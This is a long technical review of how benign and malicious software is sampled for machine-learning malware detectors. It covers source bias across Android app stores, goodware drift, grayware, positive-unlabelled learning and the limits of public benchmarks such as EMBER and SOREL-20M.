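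A new kind of malicious software has the same problem. Agent skills are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to give an AI agent a new ability, and a malicious one can steal passwords. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, combined public collections of skills into a benchmark with 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless ones. They tested detectors in three ways and scored them by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. The best detector that they trained was a linear classifier that used only the words in a skill:

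- With a random split, it scored 0.932.
- When no group of closely related malicious skills could be in both the training and the test set, it scored 0.916.
- When the test skills came from sources that were absent from training, it scored 0.665.

Memorised variants therefore explain little of the loss. On unfamiliar sources, the detector still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills, but it also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. The Windows classifier ten years earlier had also mistaken unfamiliar goodware for malware.

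The benchmark's make-up suggests why. Six of the 11 collections that supplied malicious skills supplied no harmless ones, and one collection supplied 1,643 of the 2,251 harmless skills that Wang and colleagues started with. A skill's source is therefore a strong clue to its class. Wang and colleagues caution that writing style, labelling policy and other factors change along with the source, so their test can't isolate one cause.

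### Goodware and malware from different app stores

Android allows a more controlled test, because researchers can get both goodware and malware from the same store. Arp and colleagues first worked out where apps would come from if a researcher sampled AndroZoo without regard to the store. An app picked at random has about an 80% chance of coming from Google Play, while an app that at least ten scanners flag has a 70% chance of coming from a Chinese store. The goodware in such a sample would therefore come mostly from Google Play and the malware mostly from Chinese stores.

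They then built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. The first added 1,000 malicious apps from the Chinese stores Anzhi and AppChina, and the second added 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. They trained a linear classifier on each dataset, once with DREBIN's features and once with those of OPSEQS, another detector.

| Measure | DREBIN, Chinese malware | DREBIN, Google Play malware | OPSEQS, Chinese malware | OPSEQS, Google Play malware |
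|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.734 |
| F1 | 0.970 | 0.886 | 0.851 | 0.722 |

With DREBIN's features, the share of malware the classifier missed rose from 3.6% to 15.4%. Accuracy barely changed, because ten out of eleven apps were harmless. The address play.google.com was among the five features that counted most towards classifying an app as harmless, so the classifier was partly recognising the store an app came from.

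Malicious apps on Google Play have got past Google's screening, so they may be harder to detect than those in Chinese stores. If so, some of the drop in this experiment is not due to a shortcut.

Chow and colleagues closed the gap by varying the goodware as well. They collected 15,000 harmless and 15,000 malicious apps from Google Play, and the same numbers from all other stores combined, for a pool of 60,000. From this pool they put together six kinds of dataset:

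- both classes from Google Play
- both classes from the other stores
- an even mix of the two groups of stores
- a mix in proportion to their size, which is mostly Google Play
- goodware from Google Play and malware from the other stores
- goodware from the other stores and malware from Google Play

Each dataset had 20,000 apps for training and 5,000 for testing. Chow and colleagues sampled each dataset three times and averaged the F1 scores, which varied little between samples. They had too few apps to also split them by date. The table shows results for DREBIN and HCC, generally the strongest of their five detectors.

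| Training apps | Test apps | DREBIN | HCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | Google Play | 0.776 | 0.813 |
| Other stores | Other stores | 0.658 | 0.782 |
| Google Play | Other stores | 0.265 | 0.261 |
| Other stores | Google Play | 0.415 | 0.348 |
| Even mix | Google Play | 0.740 | 0.799 |
| Even mix | Other stores | 0.659 | 0.781 |
| Goodware from Google Play, malware from other stores | Same arrangement | 0.899 | 0.936 |
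| Goodware from Google Play, malware from other stores | Sources swapped | 0.082 | 0.076 |
| Goodware from other stores, malware from Google Play | Same arrangement | 0.829 | 0.910 |
| Goodware from other stores, malware from Google Play | Sources swapped | 0.142 | 0.107 |

DREBIN scored 0.658 when the malware and goodware both came from stores other than Google Play, and 0.899 when the goodware came from Google Play instead. The malware came from the same pool both times, so the 0.24 gain came from changing the source of the goodware, not from easier malware.

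When DREBIN was trained on Google Play goodware and foreign malware, then tested on foreign goodware and Google Play malware, its F1 score fell to 0.082. A coin toss would score 0.17 even if only a tenth of the test apps were malicious. A detector that relied on the store to classify apps would do worse than chance on this test, because it would systematically get the classes the wrong way round.

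Such a detector can be defended on one ground. Some stores carry far more malware than others, so an app's origin is evidence about whether it is malicious. Arp and colleagues point out that a clue can be spurious for one purpose and valid for another. But whoever installs an app usually knows which store it came from, so they don't need machine learning to find out.

### Drawing both classes from one source

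Someone who thinks malware is a special case can accept all these results and still blame them on careless collection rather than anything peculiar to goodware. A researcher can take both harmless and malicious apps from the same app store, so that an app's origin gives no clue to its class. Arp and colleagues advise against mixing incompatible sources, and Chow and colleagues say that the mix of stores must be the same for goodware and malware.

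The rule removes the shortcut but doesn't make a dataset representative. The image datasets that Torralba and Efros compared mostly took both classes from the same collection, and several of their detectors still did worse with negatives from other datasets. Chow and colleagues found the same problem with apps. They trained DREBIN on Google Play apps of both classes and tested it on apps of both classes from the other stores, where it scored 0.265. A detector trained on apps from those stores scored 0.658 on them. Neither dataset had a source mismatch between classes, so that can't be the cause.

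Averaged over both groups of stores, DREBIN scored 0.717 on the group it had trained on and 0.340 on the other, a drop of 53%. The drop for car classification in 2011 was 48%. The measures differ, so the comparison is only rough, but DREBIN's performance fell between groups of app stores much as image classifiers' performance falls between datasets. The scores don't show whether unfamiliar goodware or unfamiliar malware caused more of the drop.

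Results from the even mix support the reply better. DREBIN trained on both groups of stores scored 0.740 on Google Play, against 0.776 for a specialist, and matched a specialist on the other stores. When most of the training apps came from Google Play, DREBIN scored 0.774 there but only 0.573 elsewhere. So a researcher who knows which stores a detector will cover, and takes both malware and benign apps from each, can avoid most of the loss. DeepDrebin did less well after training on the mix, scoring 0.566 on the other stores against 0.699 for a specialist.

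Tegegn and Rubin (2026), in *The Illusion of Success*, tested how much trouble remains when researchers follow the advice. They ran six published detectors on 115,558 apps from 2011 to 2023, after four steps to remove known biases:

1. They kept only the latest version of each app, so that near-copies couldn't be in both the training and the test set.
2. They looked up new VirusTotal results in January 2025, and kept apps with no detections as goodware and apps with five or more as malware.
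3. They took both classes from Google Play, in equal numbers for each year.
4. They trained on two years of apps and tested on the next two, and repeated this for ten different periods.

For comparison, Tegegn and Rubin built a second dataset in which the malicious and harmless apps had to come from different sources. Its 35,754 malicious apps came from VirusShare, which has no goodware, so the researchers added an equal number of harmless apps from AndroZoo for each year. Four of the six detectors scored significantly higher on this dataset, and all six did when the researchers left out the period with the fewest apps. The difference in sources also hid most of the decline in recall from the first test year to the second.

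When the harmless and malicious apps came from different sources, file size alone helped tell them apart. The average harmless app in the mismatched dataset was 17.5 MB and the average malicious one 7.3 MB, compared with 17.3 and 14.3 MB in the Google Play dataset. Tegegn and Rubin ranked apps by size alone and calculated the average precision, which would be about 50% for guessing because the classes were equal in number. It was 72.3% with mismatched sources and 51.6% with one source. The second figure averages results that ranged from 44.1% to 62.0% across periods, so even on Google Play, size was a useful clue in some years.

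They also repeated the tests with nine harmless apps for every malicious one, and F1 dropped by an average of 19.7% on both datasets. On the Google Play apps, the drop ranged from 11.5% for MaMaDroid to 26.0% for RevealDroid, a detector that counts calls to Android's functions. Removing the source mismatch therefore didn't make the class ratio less important, which supports the 2019 study's main point.

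Cleaning a dataset may also make it differ from what is in the app store. Tegegn and Rubin acknowledge that keeping one version per app can remove malware that imitates a genuine app, and that requiring zero detections removes harmless apps that a scanner has flagged by mistake. Recent malware is also scarce. After removing duplicates, they found fewer than 100 malicious apps a year in AndroZoo from 2024 onwards, too few to include. Such shortages help explain why researchers keep using VirusShare and mixing sources.

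### What package names still reveal

Tegegn and Rubin also built a deliberately bad detector, called SIM, that ignores what an app's code does. It looks only at the names of the packages that Android developers group their code into, such as App.OrderBuzz. It keeps the 1,000 names that best separate the classes in training and gives each a weight.

On average, SIM's F1 was only about 5% lower than that of DREBIN, the best of the six real detectors. When trained on Google Play apps from 2018 and 2019 and tested on those from 2020 and 2021, SIM beat all six. Taking both classes from one store had made file size almost useless, but names still worked.

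Tegegn and Rubin treat this as proof that the datasets still contain correlations with no real meaning, but there is another possible explanation. They had kept only one version of each app, so a name could help only if different apps shared it, and apps mostly share names when they share code, such as an advertising library or the output of an app-building tool. If malware authors keep reusing the same component, its name is a fair sign of malware. SIM also worked on apps newer than the ones it had trained on, which is harder to explain as a pure accident of sampling.

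Their experiment can't separate the two explanations. Renaming the packages in the test apps, which leaves the apps' behaviour unchanged, could do so. If the six real detectors kept their scores while SIM's collapsed, they would be responding to something more than names. DREBIN's score might fall, though, because it records an app's components, whose names usually include the package name.

Even on the more generous explanation, a high score on a cleaned, single-source dataset doesn't show that a detector recognises malicious behaviour. The scores also depended more on the apps than on the method. The six detectors' average F1 ranged from 65.1% to 93.5% across periods, even though Tegegn and Rubin had prepared every period in the same way. In the period where they did worst, the detectors made many of the same mistakes. Of the apps that DREBIN or RevealDroid misclassified, 72.9% were misclassified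 by both.

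## Is goodware a bounded class?

Pendlebury and colleagues thought goodware was less likely than "not cat" to grow without limit, but they didn't say what would limit it. Goodware could be bounded in at least three ways. It could be finite, so that someone could in principle list every harmless program. It could be stable, so that next year's harmless programs resemble this year's. Or the available sample could be representative, so that the harmless programs researchers can collect resemble the ones they can't.

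A class can be bounded in one of these senses and not in the others. An app store with a fixed list of apps is finite, but a detector trained on its apps may learn little about office software for Windows. A class could also grow forever and still be covered, if every new program looked like an old one. Coverage matters most for a classifier because it determines whether the classifier will recognise harmless programs it has never seen.

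### Finite in number

Being finite doesn't distinguish goodware from "not cat". A store's list of apps is finite, and Tegegn and Rubin put Google Play's at about 2.5 million. But so is the number of photographs in the world on any given day, and that doesn't make "not cat" any easier to sample.

The lists also keep getting longer. AndroZoo held 8.5 million apps when Pendlebury and colleagues used it for their 2019 paper. It held about three times as many, over 25 million, when Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues described it in *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT* (2025).

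Some of this growth comes from old apps that AndroZoo acquired late. Chow and colleagues sampled malware dated 2014 to 2018 from the archive as it stood in 2025, then sampled again using only apps that AndroZoo had collected by 2017 for the earlier years and by early 2019 for the later ones. The two sets of samples had noticeably different mixes of malware families because the archive had since gained malicious apps with old creation dates. The researchers didn't repeat this for goodware, but the same crawlers collect both classes, so AndroZoo's collection of harmless apps from 2014 is probably still growing too.

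The other reading of "grow arbitrarily" is that a researcher can add as many negatives as they like, and it fits goodware nearly as well. The 2019 dataset had 116,993 harmless apps, and AndroZoo had millions more. Pendlebury and colleagues stopped at that number to keep malware at 10% of the data and to save computing time. They estimated that extracting the features of every app in AndroZoo would take up to three years on their three servers. Image researchers also have to choose a class ratio and work within a computing budget.

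### Stable over time

Goodware probably changes more slowly than malware. *Transcending Transcend* (2020), a study of how to detect ageing malware classifiers, attributes drift to the profit motive. Malware authors earn money by getting past app stores and antivirus companies, so they keep disguising their code and looking for new ways to attack. The maker of a calculator app has no such incentive, though the app will still change when Android adds functions or advertising libraries release new versions.

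Tegegn and Rubin's results fit this. They measured their six detectors' accuracy on each class in each of the first two years after training. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over the detectors and test periods.

| Dataset | Class | First test year | Second test year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes from Google Play | Malware | 80.3 | 67.4 | −12.9 |
| Both classes from Google Play | Goodware | 92.4 | 90.0 | −2.4 |
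| Malware from VirusShare, goodware from AndroZoo | Malware | 86.0 | 83.8 | −2.2 |
| Malware from VirusShare, goodware from AndroZoo | Goodware | 93.6 | 91.0 | −2.6 |

On the Google Play data, accuracy on malware fell five times as far as accuracy on goodware. In the worst period, the detectors trained on apps from 2014 and 2015 caught 74.9% of the malware from 2016 but only 31.1% of the malware from 2017. Their accuracy on goodware fell from 93.0% to 90.4%. On the VirusShare data, accuracy fell about equally for the two classes, but the source mismatch there hides most of the drift in malware.

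The small decline in goodware accuracy does more damage than it seems to. False alarms rose from 7.6% of harmless apps to 10.0%, an increase of almost a third, and there are many more harmless apps than malicious ones. Suppose that 10% of apps are malware and the detectors have the average accuracies from the Google Play data:

| What gets worse after the first year | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
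| Nothing | 54% | 0.65 |
| Only accuracy on malware | 50% | 0.57 |
| Only accuracy on goodware | 47% | 0.59 |
| Both | 43% | 0.52 |

A 2.4-point drop on goodware lowers F1 nearly as much as a 12.9-point drop on malware, and it lowers precision more. Goodware may be fairly stable, but it has to be very stable for a detector to work well in an app store.

Accuracy on goodware could also stay above 90% even if goodware changed a great deal. Tegegn and Rubin infer that most classifiers label an app benign when it doesn't resemble anything in their training data, so an unfamiliar harmless app would get the right label by default.

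Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, tested the effect of goodware more directly. They used the Transcendent dataset, which covers 2014 to 2018, kept only its five largest malware families, and trained a linear classifier on the first six months. They split each later month's apps in half, tested on one half, and used the other to train two more classifiers. Both received the original training data and that month's malware, but only one also received that month's goodware. If goodware had drifted, the classifier with up-to-date goodware should have clearly beaten the one without it, but their scores were almost the same.

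They traced most of the loss to two malware families, Dnotua and Airpush. Dnotua didn't appear in the first six months. Adding some of its samples to the original training data made the classifier much better over the following years, though its F1 still fell in some months. Airpush was in the training data but changed over time. A classifier trained on early Airpush samples and goodware caught only 51% of later Airpush samples. The same procedure caught all later samples of Revmob, a family whose apps kept contacting the same web address.

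This is the best evidence that goodware is stable, because adding current goodware would have helped if the detector had been right only because its default label happened to be correct. But about 95% of Transcendent's harmless apps are on Google Play, so the experiment mostly shows that one store's goodware didn't change much in five years. The classifier was also simple, and the data left out the smaller families. On the full Transcendent data, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues found that the false positive rates of five detectors varied a lot over time, far more than on APIGraph. They attribute the difference to APIGraph's source mismatch, which makes goodware easy to recognise.

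### Covered by the available sample

The stability experiments compare this year's goodware with last year's from the same place, but a detector may also have to judge harmless programs from places that no dataset includes, such as a payroll program that a company writes for its own staff. The company has little reason to upload the program to a public scanning service, and may have good reasons not to. *MLRan* (2025), which presents a dataset for detecting ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment), describes varied goodware as hard to collect because there is so much software and licences restrict sharing it.

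Even with a complete list, researchers must choose which harmless programs to use. JavaScript programmers share code through npm, a public registry whose packages anyone can look up. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) uses 7,288 harmless packages selected by monthly downloads. The paper describes its precision figures as conservative because popular packages have larger and more varied code and set off significantly more false alarms than packages picked at random. The same detector would get a better score if the harmless packages were sampled from the registry at random.

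How much coverage a detector needs depends partly on how it labels unfamiliar files. The Android detectors seem to call an unfamiliar app benign. The Windows classifier that Raff and colleagues trained on Microsoft's own files called unfamiliar files malicious. Its training goodware was so uniform that goodware was easier to recognise than malware. A narrow sample of harmless files can therefore teach a detector to label everything else as malware.

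### What grayware does to the boundary

Researchers also make goodware look more clearly bounded than it is by excluding grayware. Pendlebury and colleagues left out about 1.1 million grayware apps, roughly 13% of AndroZoo.

Some of these are probably ordinary harmless apps. If each of VirusTotal's 70 or so scanners wrongly flagged just 0.2% of harmless files, and their errors were independent, 13% of harmless files (1 − 0.998⁷⁰) would have at least one detection. Real scanners' errors aren't independent, since some copy each other's verdicts, and many grayware apps really are a nuisance to their users. But even a low error rate can make a "no detections" rule discard a large part of the class it is meant to define.

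A detector in use has to deal with grayware too. For example, a set of 1,000 apps might contain 87 malware, 130 grayware and 783 goodware apps. Suppose a detector flags 70 of the malware apps, 65 of the grayware and 8 of the goodware. A test without grayware would give it a precision of 90% (70 out of 78). With grayware included, its precision is 49% (70 out of 143) if the user regards grayware as harmless and 94% (135 out of 143) if the user wants it blocked. The reported precision is therefore a poor guide to false alarms until someone decides how to treat grayware, which Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues call an open problem.

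### Learning without labelled goodware

If nobody can collect representative goodware, one option is positive-unlabelled learning, which doesn't need goodware labels. It trains a classifier on known malware and a large set of unlabelled files, most of them harmless and some malicious.

Elkind, the chief data scientist of DNSFilter, a company that blocks dangerous web addresses, argues in *Where we're going, we don't need (negative) labels* that this describes what security researchers already have. Elkind reports that every talk at a 2023 conference on machine learning in security mentioned in passing that benign labels are impossible to get, and that the speakers then improvised some. Benign labels are often missing or cover only trivial cases, such as Microsoft's software or the most popular websites.

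A little algebra shows why unlabelled files can stand in for goodware. Let π be the share of malware in the pile, r the detector's recall and f its false positive rate. The share of the pile that the detector flags is

q = πr + (1 − π)f,

and so

f = (q − πr) / (1 − π).

A researcher can measure q on the pile and r on known malware held out of training, without labelling any harmless files. Suppose the detector flags 10% of the pile and has 90% recall. If 8% of the pile is malware (π = 0.08), the detector's false positive rate is (0.10 − 0.072) / 0.92 = 3%, but if only 5% is malware, the rate is 5.8%. Positive-unlabelled learning therefore still requires an estimate of how much software is malicious, and there is no agreed figure even for Android. It also assumes that the known malware resembles the malware in the pile, but Elkind points out that the most effective attackers take care not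 to be caught and labelled.

The method that Elkind tested, called (TED)ⁿ, estimates π as it goes. It works in rounds:

1. It trains a classifier that treats every unlabelled file as harmless.
2. It looks for a score so high that only malware exceeds it. If 40% of the known malware scores above that point, and 4% of the unlabelled files do, then about 10% of the unlabelled files are malware.
3. It removes that fraction of the unlabelled training files, starting with those that look most like malware.
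4. It trains again on what remains, and repeats the process until the training error settles.

Elkind tested (TED)ⁿ on EMBER by hiding the labels of all the harmless files and of between 5% and 55% of the malicious ones. A comparison classifier treated all the unlabelled files as harmless. (TED)ⁿ had a significantly lower error rate at only five of the eleven settings, mostly those with the most hidden malware. The two methods had similar error rates when Elkind used EMBER's own 300,000 unlabelled files instead. (TED)ⁿ did worse throughout on one measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes, because it was badly wrong about a few files.

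Elkind suspects that the third step is partly to blame. When the classifier mistakes an unusual harmless file for malware, the method discards the file, so the classifier never learns that such files can be harmless. This is a serious weakness if goodware is an open class, because a narrow sample lacks these unusual files. Elkind's classifier was also weaker than the one Anderson and Roth trained on EMBER, and a stronger classifier should discard fewer harmless files by mistake.

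Positive-unlabelled learning removes the need to label every file, but the unlabelled files still have to cover the software on the computers that the detector will protect, so they have to come from those computers. A company that scans its customers' files has such a collection, including the customers' in-house programs. An academic who downloads unlabelled files from a public archive has the same gaps in coverage as before.

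### Security tasks with open negatives

Goodware looks more manageable than some other negative classes in computer security. Malware often finds its controller by generating long, random-looking web addresses, which a detector has to tell from legitimate ones. Elkind used a public dataset with 832,271 generated addresses and 603,387 harmless ones from a list of the million most popular sites. On this dataset, (TED)ⁿ had a lower error rate than the simpler method at every setting and came close to matching a classifier that had all the labels.

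But Elkind also explains why these negatives are a poor sample. Popular addresses tend to be short and memorable, and are often made of English words. A company that filters addresses could keep a list of the popular ones and let them through, so it needs help with obscure and newly registered addresses, and people keep registering more of these. Choosing popular negatives therefore made this task easier, although it made the npm task harder.

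In network traffic, the negative class is everything that people and machines legitimately do online. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010), a study of machine learning for intrusion detection, distinguishes misuse detection, which searches for known kinds of attack, from anomaly detection, which learns what normal activity looks like and reports departures from it. An anomaly detector might record each session's length and data volume, and report any session far from the usual cluster. It would then report a first overnight backup to a new server as an intrusion. Unless the training traffic covers every normal thing users might do, the detector will keep reporting new but harmless behaviour.

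Realistic network traffic is also hard to share. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, citing Sommer and Paxson, say privacy is the main obstacle. They add that two artificial substitutes, the DARPA and KDD99 datasets, failed because the process used to create them left artefacts in the data. Pendlebury and colleagues note that a 1% false positive rate on network traffic can mean millions of false alarms and only thousands of real detections.

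Website fingerprinting is even more plainly open. Someone who watches an encrypted connection can't read the pages, but the sizes and timing of the data packets may reveal which site the user is visiting. The observer trains a classifier on a list of monitored sites, and the negative class is the rest of the web. Suppose one visit in 1,000 goes to a monitored site, and the classifier recognises 90% of those visits and wrongly reports 0.5% of the others. Out of 100,000 visits, it correctly reports 90 and wrongly reports about 500, a precision of 15%. A "closed-world" test, where users visit only monitored sites, would produce no false alarms of this kind.

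Android goodware falls between these tasks and a bounded class. Windows goodware is closer to network traffic because much of it is private.

### A test with pooled goodware

A malware version of Torralba and Efros's pooled-negatives experiment would keep the malware the same and pool goodware from several sources. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 turned up no such experiment, though an older or differently described one may exist.

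In their benchmark of agent skills, Wang and colleagues measured how often a detector flagged harmless skills from two collections. When the training set could include other skills from those collections, the detector flagged 11.3% of the harmless skills from one collection and none from the other. When the training set included nothing from either collection, it flagged 64.4% (293 of 455) and 52.2% (47 of 90). They warn that the difference doesn't measure the effect of the source alone, because the two tests used different sets of skills and differed in other ways too.

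The other is the experiment in which Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues moved detectors between Google Play and other stores. It changed both classes at once, but a test on an even mix of stores helps to separate them. Each test set had 500 malicious and 4,500 harmless apps, which means that

F1 = 2 × (malware caught) / (500 + apps flagged).

The F1 on an even mix is therefore a weighted average of the F1 scores on the two groups of stores, and the group with more flagged apps gets more weight. DREBIN, trained on Google Play, scored 0.776 there, 0.265 on the other stores and 0.422 on the mix. Equal weights would have given 0.52, so DREBIN must have flagged many more apps from the other stores than from Google Play. The three scores imply that it wrongly flagged at least about 1,100 of the 4,500 harmless apps from the other stores, and at most about 290 of the 4,500 from Google Play.

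This is a rough estimate, because the published scores are averages over several samples. For DREBIN trained on the other stores, no set of counts fits the three scores exactly. The closest fit suggests that it failed in the opposite way, missing most of Google Play's malware but rarely flagging its goodware. Still, the first result is substantial evidence that Google Play's goodware doesn't cover the harmless apps in other stores.

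A proper test would take the counts from the market experiment and the design from Torralba and Efros:

1. Choose several sources of harmless apps, such as Google Play, Anzhi, AppChina and F-Droid, and match them by date and labelling rule.
2. For each store with enough malware, train a detector on 10,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious apps, all from that store.
3. Test it on 500 new malicious apps and 4,500 new harmless apps from the same store.
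4. Test it again on the same 500 malicious apps, with 4,500 harmless apps drawn equally from the other sources.

The malware and the detector are the same in both tests, so recall can't change, and any difference in F1 comes from false alarms. If the detector catches 400 of the 500 malicious apps and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, its F1 is 0.85. If it wrongly flags 5%, its F1 is 0.71.

A malware version of the 2011 experiment could add a second detector, trained on goodware from all the sources but with the same total number of apps. This would distinguish unfamiliar negatives from difficult ones, which the original could not do. If the second detector also raised many false alarms on the pool, the pooled apps would be hard to classify. The test should also report results on grayware separately, since leaving it out would remove many of the most likely false alarms.

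The most direct way to test the 2019 claim would be to repeat the experiment while adding sources to the training set. Researchers would keep the number of training apps fixed, always test on a source left out of training, and plot the false positive rate against the number of training sources. If the rate fell to that of a source included in training after three or four stores, goodware would be bounded for the purposes of detection, however many apps there were. If each new source kept bringing new false alarms, goodware would be as open a class as "not cat". The answer could easily differ between Android and Windows. On Windows, researchers would need companies to run the detector on their private software and report the number of false alarms.

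## Are there too few malware benchmarks to compare?

Pendlebury and colleagues also set malware apart from images because malware research had fewer benchmarks, which was clearly true when they wrote. In 2018 Anderson and Roth reported that researchers had no agreed set of malicious and harmless files for comparing detectors. They presented EMBER as the first large public one they knew of, and hoped it would do for malware detection what image benchmarks had done for computer vision.

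A shortage of malware benchmarks could leave researchers testing on different data, unable to tell whose detector is better. It could also keep them from comparing datasets with each other, which is how Torralba and Efros found bias in image datasets in 2011.

### The public supply

Many more datasets are available in 2026, and the table shows some of the main ones. The counts for the older Android sets come from Tegegn and Rubin, and most of the Windows counts come from *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026). The last row is the dataset from *Binary-30K* (Bommarito, 2025).

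| Dataset | Files | Period | Malware | Goodware | Form of the goodware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalGenome | Android | 2010–2011 | 1,260 | none | – |
| Drebin malware set | Android | published 2014 | 5,560 | none | – |
| AMD | Android | 2010–2016 | 24,553 | none | – |
| EMBER, 2018 version | Windows | up to 2018 | 400,000 | 400,000 | measurements |
| SOREL-20M | Windows | 2017–2019 | about 10 million | about 10 million | measurements |
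| BODMAS | Windows | 2019–2020 | 57,293 | 77,142 | measurements, perhaps files |
| ERMDS | Windows | 2022 | 76,662 | 30,229 | measurements |
| TRITIUM | Windows | 2022 | 19,712 | 17,785 | measurements |
| EMBER2024 | six formats | 2023–2024 | 1,622,315 | 1,616,000 | measurements |
| Binary-30K | four operating systems | 2012–2025 | about 8,000 | about 21,800 | files |

There are others, such as LAMDA, which covers over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025.

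Some of these numbers are uncertain. Vieira and colleagues report SOREL-20M as half malware and half benign, whereas *Knowledge-Based Dataset for Training PE Malware Detection Models* (2023) lists about 15 million labelled files and over 4 million unlabelled ones. Bommarito's text also gives an equal split, but the comparison table in the same paper lists SOREL-20M as 100% malware. Bommarito says BODMAS includes raw files for both classes, while Vieira and colleagues mention only measurements and metadata. Vieira and colleagues also swap the two ERMDS counts, but their own test results show that this must be a mistake.

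The older Android datasets contain only malware, so researchers have to find their own goodware. Two papers that both report results on Drebin may therefore have used entirely different goodware.

Drebin is still the most popular choice for Android malware. Tegegn and Rubin reviewed 158 papers published up to early 2025 that propose machine-learning detectors for Android malware. They found that 37% used the Drebin malware set, 32% used AndroZoo, 32% used VirusShare and 22% used MalGenome (many used more than one). AndroZoo and VirusShare are repositories, not benchmarks, and most papers sampled from them in their own way.

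The detectors also make the papers hard to compare. Only 60% of the papers compared their detector with at least one earlier one, and another 5% just copied scores from other papers. Of the 158 detectors, 27 had public code. Tegegn and Rubin tried the 25 that analyze apps without running them, and only ten worked without major repairs.

### EMBER2024

Joyce and colleagues released EMBER2024 because academics could not get enough recent, well-labelled files to compare their detectors with other people's. The most recent large dataset with both malware and goodware was six years old, and newer ones had no goodware. Researchers at more than 350 institutions had cited the original EMBER over 600 times, which showed that there was demand for such a dataset.

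The dataset has the same number of files for each of 64 weeks, half of them malicious. The first 52 weeks are for training and the last 12 for testing, so everyone who uses this split tests on the same later files. Joyce and colleagues expect the dataset to go out of date, so they published the code for building a new one the same way.

EMBER2024 fixes the dates and the test procedure, but half its files are malware, so precision or F1 on the test set would be far higher than in real use. The 12-week test is also too short to show much drift.

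### Why goodware is hard to share

Copyright limits what the EMBER team can share. Teachers from high school to graduate school have written to the team, which replies that it is "still legally unable to provide benign files". It instead publishes a fingerprint of each file, so that anyone with access to VirusTotal can download the original.

*Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?* (Patel, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that a VirusTotal licence costs $400,000 a year. According to Chow and colleagues, VirusTotal limits a user to 500 queries a day. Looking up EMBER's 800,000 labelled files at that rate would take more than four years. VirusTotal also forbids its customers to share the files they download or the verdicts of individual antivirus companies.

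Researchers can share malware, but Anderson and Roth worried about sending it to people who don't know how to handle it safely. *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) addressed this by "disarming" about 10 million malicious files, setting two fields in each file's header to zero and leaving the rest of the program intact for study. This makes malware safer to share, but there is no similar way to get around copyright restrictions.

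Some goodware is free to share, but it isn't typical. Bommarito describes Assemblage, which contains 890,000 Windows programs and 428,000 Linux programs that its makers built themselves, and no malware. Binary-30K takes its goodware from Windows installations and Linux distributions, and its malware from SOREL-20M and Malware Bazaar, a site for exchanging malware samples. Much the same arrangement led Raff and colleagues' classifier to rely on signs of Microsoft. Researchers who want harmless files that anyone can download will often end up with goodware and malware from different sources.

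Datasets also lose files over time. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild EMBER by downloading its labelled files from VirusTotal. They got all but eight of the 400,000 malicious files, but 50,006 of the 400,000 harmless ones were missing. Someone who trains on raw EMBER files today therefore has a different set of harmless files from the one EMBER's makers chose, and a narrower one if the missing programs were unusual.

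Whole repositories can go offline too. VirusShare was down in May and June 2025 because of hardware faults, and Chow and colleagues could not repeat some of their analyses on APIGraph, which takes most of its malware from VirusShare. They call AndroZoo and VirusTotal single points of failure. AndroZoo had grown to 448 terabytes by 2024, and a single research team maintains it.

### Cross-dataset tests on Windows files

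Researchers have run cross-dataset tests despite these obstacles. In the paper that introduced EMBER, Anderson and Roth tested a free malware classifier from Adobe. It had been trained on about 100,000 malicious and 16,000 harmless files, and the harmless ones came largely from Windows itself. On EMBER's test set, the classifier flagged 53% of the harmless files as malware and missed 8% of the malicious ones. Anderson and Roth thought this was consistent with earlier suspicions of dataset bias, but noted that the training data were also old.

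Vieira and colleagues used six Windows datasets, the same number that Torralba and Efros used for cars. All six describe each file with the 2,381 numbers that EMBER uses, so a detector trained on one dataset can run on any other. They trained several detectors on EMBER and BODMAS combined and tested them on the rest. The table shows results for the detector that did best on held-out files from its own training datasets, which is built from many small decision trees.

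The AUC is the chance, in percent, that the detector ranks a random malicious file above a random harmless one, so random guessing scores 50. It is unrelated to AUT. The next two columns give the percentage of malware that the detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% or 0.1% of harmless files.

| Tested on | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.1% false positives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
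| EMBER and BODMAS, held-out files | 99.84 | 97.50 | 91.25 | 98.27 |
| TRITIUM | 99.79 | 96.28 | 81.10 | 98.22 |
| INFERNO | 97.72 | 86.47 | 81.91 | 92.30 |
| SOREL-20M | 94.92 | 35.46 | 14.78 | 83.50 |
| ERMDS | 55.03 | 9.36 | 2.97 | 83.73 |

INFERNO and ERMDS don't show much about dataset bias, because their makers weren't trying to sample ordinary files. INFERNO's malware comes from tools that security testers use to imitate attackers, and ERMDS consists of files disguised in various ways. INFERNO is also very small, with 1,432 harmless files, so a false positive rate of 0.1% means mistaking only one or two of them for malware.

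SOREL-20M is the important case because Harang and Rudd built it for the same purpose as EMBER, to provide a large sample of Windows files for training detectors. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) reports that the SOREL-20M test set had 1,360,622 malicious and 2,834,441 harmless files. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 97.5% of the malware in its own datasets but only 35.5% in SOREL-20M.

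SOREL-20M is easy for a detector that has trained on it. Harang and Rudd's own detectors, trained on SOREL-20M, caught over 90% of its malware at a 0.1% false positive rate, while the detector trained on EMBER and BODMAS caught 14.8%. Comparing detectors on the same test set, as in the columns of the 2011 table, is the way to check whether that set is simply harder.

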